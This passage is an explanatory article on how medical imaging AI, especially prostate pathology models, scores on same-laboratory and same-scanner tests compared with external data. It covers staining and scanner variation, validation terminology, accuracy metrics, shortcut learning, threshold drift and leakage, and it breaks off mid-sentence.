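# Same-laboratory and same-scanner testing of medical AI, and how accuracy changes on external data

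## What differs between laboratories and scanners, and how is accuracy scored?

Medical imaging AI programs take a scan, or a photograph of stained tissue, and return a diagnosis, a grade or a probability of disease. Developers measure a program's accuracy on patients whose images were not used to build it, but those images often come from the same laboratory and scanner as the training data. Such a matched test leaves out many of the differences the program will encounter at another hospital, so its result is usually best read as an optimistic estimate. Most of the detailed evidence comes from digital pathology, where models read scanned tissue slides, and especially from prostate biopsies.

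Szolnoky, Blilie and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Holes*, trained a model to detect cribriform growth in prostate cancer, in which sheets of cancer cells have sieve-like holes. The finding signals a poor prognosis and rules out active surveillance, in which doctors monitor a cancer instead of treating it. On new patients from the Swedish and Norwegian cohorts that had also supplied training slides, the model correctly identified 93% of the slides without cribriform growth as negative. On slides from Aichi Medical University in Japan, that figure fell to 49%, although the model detected every slide with cribriform growth.

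The Aichi sample had only 45 cribriform-free slides, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval (33% to 63%) is far below 93%. An unfamiliar make of scanner cannot be the whole explanation either. The study's protocol, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025), lists the Aichi scanner under the same type number as a machine in Stavanger, Norway, that had scanned training slides. But the individual machine was new, and so were the patients, the laboratory that prepared the tissue and the pathologist who labelled it.

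### From biopsy to pixels

A prostate biopsy usually yields six to twelve thin cores of tissue. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how laboratories prepare the tissue. It begins to decay once it loses its blood supply, so the laboratory fixes it by soaking it in a formaldehyde solution, which links its proteins together and hardens it. Poor fixation distorts cell shapes. Technicians then remove the water with alcohol and xylene, replace it with paraffin wax and set the tissue in a wax block. The tissue's orientation in the block determines which plane through it is visible, and the sponge or paper that held it in place can appear in the image.

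A slicing machine called a microtome cuts the block into sections 2–5 µm (thousandths of a millimetre) thick. Nuclei overlap in sections that are too thick, and folds in the tissue can make the scanner lose focus. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* (Inoue and Yagi, 2020) gives the usual target thickness as 3–4 µm in Japan and 4–5 µm in the United States, but the actual thickness can vary within a single section. With identical staining, a thicker section looks darker and less distinct.

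An unstained tissue section is almost transparent. The routine stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), turns nuclei blue-purple and most of the remaining tissue pink. The balance between the two dyes varies even within one laboratory. Inoue and Yagi cite an experiment in which the same tissue was stained repeatedly, and the ratio of the dyes differed by 0.47% on average within a day and by 8.32% between days. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* attributes such variation to dyes degrading in storage, temperature, section thickness, and pathologists' preferences for pinker or bluer slides. The human eye compensates for differences in stain, as *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology* notes, but they can affect digital analysis more.

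A technician then seals the section under a coverslip, sometimes with an air bubble, and a scanner turns the glass slide into a whole-slide image. The image of a large specimen can exceed 100,000 pixels on each side. Scanners with the same 40× magnification can have different pixel sizes. According to Dammak and colleagues, one may record 0.5 µm per pixel and another 0.25 µm, so a nucleus 8 µm wide would span 16 pixels on the first and 32 on the second. The scanners in the protocol by Mulliqi and colleagues have pixel sizes from 0.22 to 0.50 µm. Software can resample every image to a common pixel size, but it cannot restore detail that the lens never resolved or that poor focus blurred.

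Scanners also differ in how they build the image. Some photograph square tiles and stitch them together, which can leave seams or cut a cell in two, while others scan the slide in lines, which can leave faint bands. Each manufacturer processes colour in its own proprietary way, so the same slide has different colours on different scanners, including different models from one company. These colour differences can change a result. Inoue and Yagi cite a comparison of automated scoring for HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment, in which about 20–30% of the cases scored 2+ on one scanner were classed differently on another. Hamamatsu, Philips, Aperio and 3DHISTECH scanners also write files in their own formats, and compression methods such as JPEG discard some fine detail to save space.

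Staining and scanning affect the image differently. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, analysed matching patches of tissue under 11 staining conditions and on seven slide scanners. The difference in colour between the two dyes, measured as an angle, varied more with the staining (a standard deviation of 3.7°) than with the scanner (1.9°). The intensity of the dyes varied slightly more with the scanner. The exact proportions are specific to those staining conditions and scanners, but they give good reason to doubt that standardising only the staining or only the scanning would make the images alike.

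A model ordinarily has to work with the file it gets, whereas a pathologist who receives a spoiled slide can usually ask the laboratory for a new section.

Equipment and settings also shape radiology images. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask researchers to report the manufacturer, the MRI sequence, the CT energy and tube current, the slice thickness and the resolution. A lower tube current gives a noisier CT image, and a thicker slice blurs small structures into their surroundings. CT and MRI scanners also compute the image from raw measurements, a step called reconstruction. Different reconstruction methods can turn the same measurements into a smooth image or a sharp, grainy one.

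### Training, tuning and test data

Developers divide their data into three parts. They use the training data to set the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an image into a score. They use the tuning data to choose between designs, decide when to stop training and set the threshold, the score above which the model calls a case positive. They then measure the finished model on the test data. If a team tries fifty designs on the test data and keeps the best one, part of that design's lead is luck, which inflates the published score.

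Mulliqi and colleagues guard against this with a design freeze. They locked their model and its thresholds on 16 August 2024 and allowed no changes once they opened the test cohorts.

Training and test data must be split by patient rather than by image. Cores from one man may contain the same tumour, and the same laboratory often prepares them together. If some of his slides are used for training and others for testing, a model can score well by matching tissue it was trained on. Mulliqi and colleagues therefore keep all of a patient's slides in the same part of the split. They assign samples without a patient identifier to development, where an overlap cannot inflate the test score. Rescanning creates a similar problem. The team digitised each of 287 Swedish slides on five scanners, so the main test counts each slide only once. These precautions do not separate the test from the training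 laboratory or its scanner, so a model can still score well by using a shortcut, such as a scanner tint that happens to accompany cancer.

### The several meanings of "validation"

The literature has no settled word for the final test of a model. Machine-learning researchers traditionally use "validation" to mean tuning, while in medicine the word suggests a check of the finished product. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, examined 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images. The word meant tuning alone in 118 papers (58.7%), testing alone in 74 (36.8%), and both in nine.

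Prostate research also uses "validation" in different senses. Swiderska-Chadaj, de Bel and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of rescanning and normalization on convolutional neural network performance*, used their "validation" slides to decide when to stop training. Mulliqi and colleagues use "internal validation" for the matched test after the design freeze. *Prostate-Specific Foundation Models for Enhanced Detection of Clinically Significant Cancer* (2025), an MRI study, uses "internal validation" for a random 20% of the 1,404 development scans, and its matched tests use two further cohorts. *The impact of tissue detection on diagnostic artificial intelligence algorithms* (2025) uses "validation" for early stopping and "validation cohorts" for the final evaluation.

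Guidelines do not agree on how to use the word "validation". *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)* uses "validation set" to mean the tuning set. Tejani and colleagues discourage the word and prefer "internal testing" and "external testing". Readers who see an "internal validation accuracy" should check whether anyone used those images to make a choice about the model. If so, the figure is a tuning score, and it may overstate the model's accuracy even more than a matched test does.

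### Scoring a yes-or-no answer

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it passes. Both require a reference standard, the diagnosis against which researchers mark the model, and in pathology this is usually the reading of one or more pathologists. For the cribriform model, the rates that Szolnoky and colleagues published correspond to these slide counts:

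| Cohort | Cribriform slides flagged | Other slides passed | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Norway (matched test) | 57 of 62 | 185 of 199 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Aichi, Japan | 28 of 28 | 22 of 45 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, here a score of 0.5, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, or AUROC) does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen disease-free one. An AUC of 1.0 means every diseased case scores higher than every disease-free one, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

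Suppose two diseased slides score 0.70 and 0.55, and three healthy slides score 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The diseased slide scores higher in five of the six diseased-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. At a threshold of 0.5, sensitivity is 2/2 and specificity is 2/3. Suppose another laboratory's darker stain then adds 0.25 to every score. The order stays the same, so the AUC does too, but two of the three healthy slides are now above the threshold and specificity drops to 1/3. The Aichi results show a similar pattern. AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.92 while specificity nearly halved, so most of the loss in accuracy there came from scores that were too high for the fixed threshold, a problem that reporting AUC alone would hide.

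A model's ranking of cases, which AUC measures, can also get worse on external data. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) describes a model that infers from a slide image how a laboratory fixed the tissue. Its AUC was 0.94 on slides from the home laboratory's Leica scanner and 0.72 on slides from each of two other sites, one with a Philips scanner and one with a 3DHISTECH scanner. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, fell from 89% to 56% and 50%. The paper attributes the drop to the scanners, although the slides also came from different sources. Staining differences alone can also affect the ranking. Schoenpflug and colleagues digitally recoloured slides from 738 colorectal cancer patients to imitate four staining conditions, then ran 306 models that predict a DNA-repair defect on them. The gap between a model's best and worst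 AUC ranged from 0.007 to 0.079.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, here the model and the reference standard, after subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected if the two raters classified slides independently, each at their usual rate of positives. In the matched test, the model and the pathologists agreed on 57 + 185 = 242 of 261 slides, so *p*ₒ = 0.927. The pathologists classified 62 slides (23.8%) as positive and the model 71 (27.2%). By chance, both would classify 0.238 × 0.272 = 6.5% of slides as positive and 55.5% as negative, so *p*ₑ = 0.620. Kappa is then 0.307 / 0.380, or 0.81.

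Kappa depends on how common the disease is, which is a weakness when comparing hospitals. If the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were tested on 2,000 slides of which only 100 were cribriform, raw agreement would stay at 93%. Chance agreement would rise to 85% because nearly every slide would be negative, and kappa would fall to 0.53. Szolnoky and colleagues report almost the same kappa, 0.55, for their three external cohorts combined, but the cause was different. Specificity had dropped to 0.70, and cribriform slides were more common than in the matched test (35% against 24%). A lower kappa at a second hospital may reflect worse model performance or only a different mix of patients, and sensitivity and specificity help distinguish the two.

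### Scoring a grade

In most of the prostate studies, the model grades cancer as well as detecting it. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the architecture of its glands, using patterns from 3 to 5 in current biopsy reports, with 5 the most aggressive. The Gleason score adds the primary and secondary patterns, so 3+4=7 means a tumour is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4. The International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) groups the scores into five grades: 3+3 is grade 1, 3+4 is grade 2, 4+3 is grade 3, any 8 is grade 4, and 9 or 10 is grade 5. Studies usually code benign tissue as 0.

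On such a scale, plain kappa treats a confusion of grades 4 and 5 as no better than a confusion of cancer with healthy tissue. Quadratically weighted kappa (QWK) weights each error by the square of its distance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is the average squared difference between the model's grade and the reference grade. *D*ₑ is the average expected after randomly shuffling the model's grades among the slides. For example, suppose two models grade six slides whose reference grades are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and *D*ₑ is 5.83 for both. The first model swaps the grades of the last two slides, so *D*ₒ is 2/6 and QWK is 0.94. The second swaps the grades of the benign slide (grade 0) and the grade 3 slide, so *D*ₒ is 18/6 and QWK is 0.49. Plain kappa is 0.60 for both models.

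QWK also depends on the mix of grades in the test set. If three of the six slides were grade 1 and three were grade 2, and a model swapped the grades of one slide from each group, it would make two one-step errors, just as the first model above did. But *D*ₑ would be only 0.5, and QWK would be 0.33 instead of 0.94. A high QWK is easier to reach in a cohort with a wide spread of grades, including many benign slides.

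The reference grades are uncertain. Mulliqi and colleagues cite kappa values between 0.30 and 0.70 for agreement between pairs of pathologists grading the same prostate tissue. A model that has learned one pathologist's grading habits can score lower at a hospital where the pathologist distinguishes patterns 3 and 4 differently, even if the images look exactly like its training data. To separate this effect from those of laboratory and scanner, Mulliqi and colleagues had their lead pathologist regrade a sample of slides from many of the cohorts, and planned to score the model against both sets of grades.

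## Why does a matched test overstate accuracy?

A model can learn patterns specific to the laboratory, scanner or pathologist behind its training data. These patterns work as well in a matched test as they did in training, even if they would not work elsewhere. A matched test will usually detect ordinary overfitting, though, because a model that has memorised its training images also does badly on new patients from its own hospital.

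### Features tied to the local stain

Cancer nuclei often stain darker than benign ones, so darkness is a legitimate diagnostic clue. A model trained on one laboratory's slides can learn roughly how dark a cancer nucleus looks there. If another laboratory stains everything more heavily, its benign nuclei may look as dark as the first laboratory's cancer nuclei, and the model will flag them. A matched test cannot reveal this error because its slides went through the same dyes and scanner as the training slides.

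This effect is hard to measure separately because a second hospital usually differs in its patients and labels as well. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) provides some early evidence. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana to train and test neural networks. A model trained only on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. A model trained only at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. Each model was trained on images from only one hospital, so it could not have learned to use differences between hospitals as a clue to pneumonia. Something else in the images, the patients or the labels must have changed.

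Both models did about as well on images from Indiana, with AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756, as on images from their training hospitals. But only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and each confidence interval there was about 0.16 wide, so a moderate fall in AUC could easily have gone unnoticed.

When a team splits one collection at random, the test data also come from the same time period as the training data. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a model to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on test patients from the original collection and 0.67 on a second collection that came from the same institution but ran 11 months longer. The equipment, the patients or the disease itself could have changed in that time, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

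### Shortcuts

A shortcut has no medical connection with the disease at all. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, give slide origin, scanner type and patient age as examples of variables that can happen to go with the diagnosis in a dataset. Suppose a hospital sends most of its suspicious biopsies to scanner A and most of its routine ones to scanner B, and a model learns to answer "cancer" for every slide from A and "benign" for every slide from B:

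| Source of the slides | Cancer | Benign | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 800 | 200 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Scanner B | 200 | 800 | 800 of 1,000 |
| New hospital with one scanner | 500 | 500 | 500 of 1,000 |

In a matched test with the same proportions, the model is right on 80% of slides, with a kappa of 0.60 and an AUC of 0.80 (counting ties as half). At the new hospital every slide comes from the same scanner, and because the model has never used the tissue, it gives every slide the same answer. Accuracy falls to 50%, kappa to 0 and AUC to 0.50.

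A real model is more likely to combine the shortcut with medical evidence. Suppose cancer and benign biopsies are equally common overall, and the tissue on a slide has an appearance that is twice as common in cancer. A model that ignores the scanner would put the odds of cancer at 2 to 1. But if cancer slides outnumber benign ones 4 to 1 on scanner A, and the ratio is reversed on scanner B, a model that also uses the scanner would put the odds at 8 to 1 (89%) on scanner A and 1 to 2 (33%) on scanner B. It would classify the same tissue as cancer on scanner A and benign on scanner B.

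Within this dataset, a model that uses both tissue and scanner makes fewer errors than one that uses tissue alone, on both the training slides and the matched test. More slides from the same two scanners would show the same pattern. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* similarly remarks that additional data do not necessarily reduce shortcut learning.

### Pneumonia and COVID-19 on chest X-rays

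Zech and colleagues also trained a model on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but 1.2% of the NIH ones, partly because most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The model reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana.

The 0.931 is also well above the same model's AUC within either hospital, which was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Much of the score came from telling the hospitals apart. When the team ranked the test images by hospital alone, the AUC was 0.861.

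To test this, Zech and colleagues built five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every cohort, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, matched test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
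| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the matched test gave almost the same result as the Indiana test. As the rates moved apart, the matched score rose by up to 0.16, but the Indiana score did not improve. The evidence that the shortcut inflated the matched score is much stronger than the evidence that it made the model worse in Indiana, where the confidence intervals for the top row (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced row (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

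A separate network correctly identified the hospital source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, but the network did not depend on it. In a sample of 100 NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

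A network trained at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified every portable X-ray as coming from either an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

Early COVID-19 datasets were a more extreme case. Many took all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced models trained on such data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, collected from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. For comparison,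 they built a second dataset from 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images, all from the Valencia region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each of two datasets and tested them on both. The AUCs were 0.992 and 0.995 on new patients from the training sources, but 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. They had expected the Valencia data to offer fewer shortcuts, but models trained on them had the same problem. In those data, the negative images came from one hospital and the positive images from several, and the two groups of images covered different periods.

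A model can score poorly on external data without having used a shortcut, so the team checked other explanations. Simpler networks had the same gap between internal and external scores. The gap also persisted when the team counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so mismatched labels are an unlikely cause.

In one pair of X-rays, the researchers then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative patient. The model's estimated probability for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. The positive patient's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of about 99%, so the model was not relying on the marker alone.

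### Two machines of the same model

The hospitals in the chest X-ray studies differed in many ways at once. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the machine. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue emits as it absorbs the light. The team used calf scans of 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. All the scans came from two machines of the same commercial model at one German hospital.

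One machine had four broken sensors, and in the other every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. After the team corrected for these faults and for several kinds of noise, a network could still identify which machine had produced an image, with an AUC of 1.0 from the full image and 0.98 from a patch of tissue 3 mm square.

They then trained disease models on 96 people at a time, always with 48 healthy people, 48 patients and 48 scans from each machine. Only the pairing of machine and disease changed. In one version, 36 of the 48 people scanned on the first machine were healthy and 36 of the 48 on the second were patients, a 3-to-1 link. In another there was no link. The test set had 64 people, and the team calculated how each model would score if machine and disease were paired differently in it. The supplement by Bender and colleagues gives these AUCs:

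| Training data | Test with the same 3-to-1 link | Test with no link | Test with every patient on the first machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-to-1 link | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| No link | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The first column is equivalent to a matched test for the model trained with the link. A developer who compared the two models using that column would have chosen the one that relied on the machine. The intervals are wide because there are only 64 people (0.72 to 0.90 for 0.82, and 0.57 to 0.79 for 0.68). But the images are the same throughout, so new patients or new laboratories cannot explain the drop.

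The team also trained a model on a dataset in which every healthy person's data came from one machine and every patient's from the other. The model learned only to tell the machines apart. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.75 on test data with the 3-to-1 link between machine and diagnosis and 0.50 on test data without it. The same calculation applies in the two-scanner example, with 80% in place of 75%.

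The result may not fully apply to slide scanners. The two photoacoustic machines were different hardware versions of one model, and the disease was hard to detect even without a shortcut, which made the shortcut more useful. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the Aichi scanner, which shared only its type number with a training scanner.

### Safeguards in the Karolinska protocol

The same risk arises in the prostate protocol by Mulliqi and colleagues, because the mix of cancer grades differs between sites and scanners. A model could learn that slides from a particular scanner tend to have higher grades. The team therefore samples the training data in a way that removes the correlation between the label and the laboratory or scanner.

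In the two-scanner example, such a scheme could draw 200 cancer and 200 benign slides from each scanner. A model that used only the scanner would then be right half the time, so training would no longer push it towards the shortcut. This leaves 1,200 of the 2,000 slides unused, unless the team draws a different selection in each round of training. Bender and colleagues warn that discarding data this way can make predictions noisier when the dataset is small. In their experiment, the balanced model's early layers still carried information about the machine, but this did not appear to affect its answers much.

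Resampling cannot help if one source supplies all the positives and the other all the negatives. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every institution in a study should supply both.

Developers can also look for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", networks that respond to one irrelevant property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method finds only shortcuts that someone has thought to build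 a detective for.

Pen marks are a shortcut specific to pathology. Pathologists often mark cancerous areas on the glass with a pen, so a model can learn that ink means cancer. It can also learn the connection indirectly, because ink may throw the scanner out of focus and blur becomes a sign of cancer too. Mulliqi and colleagues deal with the marks in several ways:

- On every slide, software detects the tissue and masks the background, which hides any ink beside the tissue.
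- In the Stockholm and Stavanger development cohorts, where the team controlled the scanning, staff washed slides that had ink on the tissue or poor focus caused by ink, and scanned them again.
- In the Dutch cohort from Radboud University Medical Center, where washing was not an option, the team excluded slides with ink on the tissue.

The team also excluded Stockholm slides whose marks contradicted the diagnosis, such as a marked slide with a benign report. This presumably removes clerical errors, but it also means that any ink left on the remaining slides agrees with the label, so the washing and masking have to be thorough.

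The protocol's main protection against inflated results is external testing, since a new laboratory and scanner are unlikely to have the same accidental links. But pathologists in many hospitals mark cancer with a pen, and a model that relied on ink could do well in all of them. Removing the ink deals with this shortcut, which an external test might never expose. Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model may learn to detect the tube and then miss patients who have not yet been treated. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones, so a COVID-19 model could exploit both in an external test.

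### A threshold fitted to local scores

Even a model that uses no shortcuts needs a threshold, which developers usually choose from local patients' scores. Suppose benign slides at the home laboratory have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.13. A threshold of 0.50 is then 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and about 94% of benign slides score below it. If another scanner raises every score by 0.12, the benign mean becomes 0.42 and the threshold is only 0.62 standard deviations above it. Specificity falls to about 73%, and false alarms per 1,000 benign slides rise from 62 to 269.

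If cancer slides at the home hospital have a mean score of 0.70 with the same spread, AUC is 0.985 on both scanners, but sensitivity rises from 94% to 99% on the new one. A scanner that lowered every score by 0.12 would instead raise specificity to 99% and reduce sensitivity to 73%, so the model would miss more than a quarter of the cancers. In either case, moving the threshold by 0.12 in the same direction as the scores would restore the original sensitivity and specificity, but the new hospital would first need enough labelled slides to detect the shift.

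Scores can also shift because the disease is more or less common in the training data than in the test data. Zech and colleagues plotted predicted probabilities of pneumonia against observed frequencies, where a slope of 1 would mean that the two rise together. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model on NIH patients and 10.4 for the NIH model on Mount Sinai patients. A model trained where a third of the images show pneumonia produces probabilities that are far too high where only one in eighty does. The study's sensitivity and specificity figures do not include this error, because the team set a new threshold for each test set to reach a sensitivity of about 95%. Mulliqi and colleagues locked their thresholds at the design freeze, so a poorly placed one will reduce the model's accuracy in the external cohorts, as it would in a hospital that installed the model as supplied.

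### The same reader for training and testing

A single pathologist graded all 36,848 slides in the Stockholm cohort, the largest in the Karolinska protocol, and the training set and matched test both include patients from that cohort. Having one grader makes the labels more consistent than having many would, but it also means a model can score well on the matched test by copying that pathologist's grading habits.

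Suppose 100 tumours are on the border between Gleason 3+4 and 4+3, and two equally good pathologists disagree about 20 of them. A model that reproduces the first pathologist's grades scores 100% against that pathologist and 80% against the second on the same images.

Part of the drop from 0.802 to 0.717 in the pneumonia study may also have come from differences in what was labeled as pneumonia. Software extracted the Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility. The NIH labels came from different software with stricter rules.

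Homeyer and colleagues recommend that several observers from different hospitals label each test set. The lead pathologist who regraded samples for Mulliqi and colleagues also graded the Stockholm slides, so a model can still score well against the new grades by copying that pathologist's habits. A score against a hospital's own grades is closer to the agreement its doctors would see.

### Leakage

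All the causes above can inflate the result of a matched test even when a team runs it correctly. Leakage, by contrast, is a mistake in which information from the test set gets into the model's development.

A matched test can overstate accuracy when a team repeatedly uses it to tune its models. Suppose a team builds 50 models that are all truly 85% accurate and compares them on 200 test slides. Chance gives each measured accuracy a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 50 results will be about 2.25 standard errors above the truth on average, so the team will report an accuracy of nearly 91%. With 2,000 test slides, the best result would average about 87%. Models trained on the same data tend to make the same errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. For this reason, Homeyer and colleagues say that a test set may be used only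 once, on the finished model.

Patient overlap inflates the score more directly. If a quarter of the test slides come from patients who also have slides in the training set, and the model is right on 98% of those but only 84% of slides from new patients, the overall accuracy is 87.5%, which is 3.5 points higher than the accuracy on new patients. This mistake is easy to make when one hospital supplies both sets, especially if patients return for repeat biopsies.

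Separate hospitals rarely share patients, so an external cohort largely avoids the problem of the same patients appearing in both the training and test data. It does not protect against repeated tuning, however. If a team sees a poor external result, changes the model and tests it on the same cohort again, it is using that cohort as tuning data.

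## How are test cohorts graded from matched to fully external?

Developers need to know while building a model whether it will stay accurate at another hospital. In a prostate protocol from the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, Mulliqi and colleagues therefore set aside data from one outside hospital that developers could test on as often as they liked. They did not use the other outside cohorts until they had frozen the model's design, and they graded those cohorts by whether each one's laboratory and scanner had also supplied training data.

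### Before the design freeze

The development slides came from the Stockholm3 screening trial, Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Sweden, Stavanger University Hospital in Norway and Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. The development set included about 80% of the patients from Stockholm3, Stavanger and Radboud, and all the patients from S:t Göran because that cohort was small and had a skewed mix of grades. For cross-validation, the team randomly divided the development patients into ten groups with a similar mix of grades. A model trains on nine groups and is tested on the tenth, and the process repeats until each group has been used for testing.

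After each change to the design, the developers also scored the model on the tuning cohorts. These were some Stockholm3 and Radboud patients and all 330 slides from Karolinska University Hospital, whose laboratory and scanner had supplied no development data. If a change improved the cross-validation score but not the Karolinska score, it had probably fitted the model more closely to the development sites. They planned to make one change at a time and freeze the design once changes stopped helping. They published their analysis plan on 7 July 2024, almost six weeks before the freeze.

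Mulliqi and colleagues set six requirements for dividing the data:

1. The data cover the variety of clinical practice, including different scanners, staining, cancer grades, rare tissue types and patients.
2. The samples are large enough for both development and testing.
3. Separate tuning cohorts, including external ones, guard against a design that suits only the development data.
4. No patient or biopsy appears in more than one part of the data.
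5. The laboratories that prepared the development slides did not prepare any slides in the external cohorts.
6. The scanners that digitised the development slides did not digitise any slides in the external cohorts.

The last three requirements determine a cohort's grade. An internal cohort meets only the fourth, a partly external cohort meets the fourth and fifth, and a fully external cohort meets all three. Mulliqi and colleagues write that internal validation "can be expected to provide an optimistic estimate" because the laboratory and scanner do not vary.

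The internal cohort, however, was only partly random. The team first included sets of special interest, such as 90 slides that a panel of 23 pathologists had graded and 24 slides of rare tissue types, and then added random patients until tuning and testing together had 20% of each source's patients. If the chosen slides are harder than average, they will lower the internal score and make the generalisation gap look smaller. The internal test is easier than an external one because it shares laboratories and scanners with the training data, but its cases are not necessarily easier.

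### Laboratory against scanner

Laboratory and scanner can each be familiar or new, which gives four combinations:

| | Scanner used for training data | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory that supplied training data** | Internal: new patients from Stockholm3, Stavanger and Radboud | No named grade; Stockholm3 slides rescanned on a Grundium scanner would belong here |
| **New laboratory** | Partly external: 58 slides from Aquesta Uropathology in Brisbane | Fully external: eleven cohorts and another 78 Aquesta slides |

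Moving across the top row changes only the scanner, provided the slides are the same or similar. Moving down the left column keeps the scanner but changes everything that comes with a new laboratory, including the tissue processing, the stain, the patients and usually the pathologist who supplied the labels. A drop there can't be attributed to staining alone, and having one pathologist regrade the slides, as the protocol does, can separate out only the effect of the labels. The bottom row shows the effect of a new scanner on slides from a new laboratory. Many studies compare only the top left with the bottom right, where everything changes at once.

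The separate effects of a new stain and a new scanner on accuracy do not have to add up to their combined effect. Suppose a benign slide scores 0.30 with the original stain and scanner, and the threshold for a positive result is 0.50. If the new stain and the new scanner each add 0.12, either change alone raises the score to only 0.42, but both together raise it to 0.54 and cause a false alarm. A model could therefore pass both intermediate tests and still fail the fully external one.

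The protocol defines "internal" inconsistently. In the main text, an internal cohort shares both the laboratory and the scanner with the development data. The caption of the study diagram uses "and/or", which would make three of the four laboratory and scanner combinations internal, including the 58 Aquesta slides that are described in the main text as partly external. The team's cohort lists follow the stricter definition.

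Even a "fully external" cohort can have ties to a model's development. One of the eleven cohorts consists of 146 slides of difficult tissue types from Karolinska University Hospital, which also supplied the outside tuning slides. It counts as fully external because the team compares it only with the development data, and its patients and scanner are new. But the developers had checked design changes against the hospital's tuning slides and could use them to set thresholds. The lead pathologist who graded the Stockholm3 training slides also graded these 146, so the labels are not independent of training either. The score on this cohort therefore deserves a little less weight than its grade suggests.

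### How new is a new scanner?

By a new scanner, Mulliqi and colleagues mean a new physical machine. Their list of serial numbers shows how much this can vary. Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark used a Hamamatsu NanoZoomer 2.0-HT with the serial number 1Z0209, and the same model with the number 760347 had scanned training slides. The 146 slides from Karolinska University Hospital likewise came from a second Aperio AT2 DX. Sorted this way, the fully external images fall into three groups:

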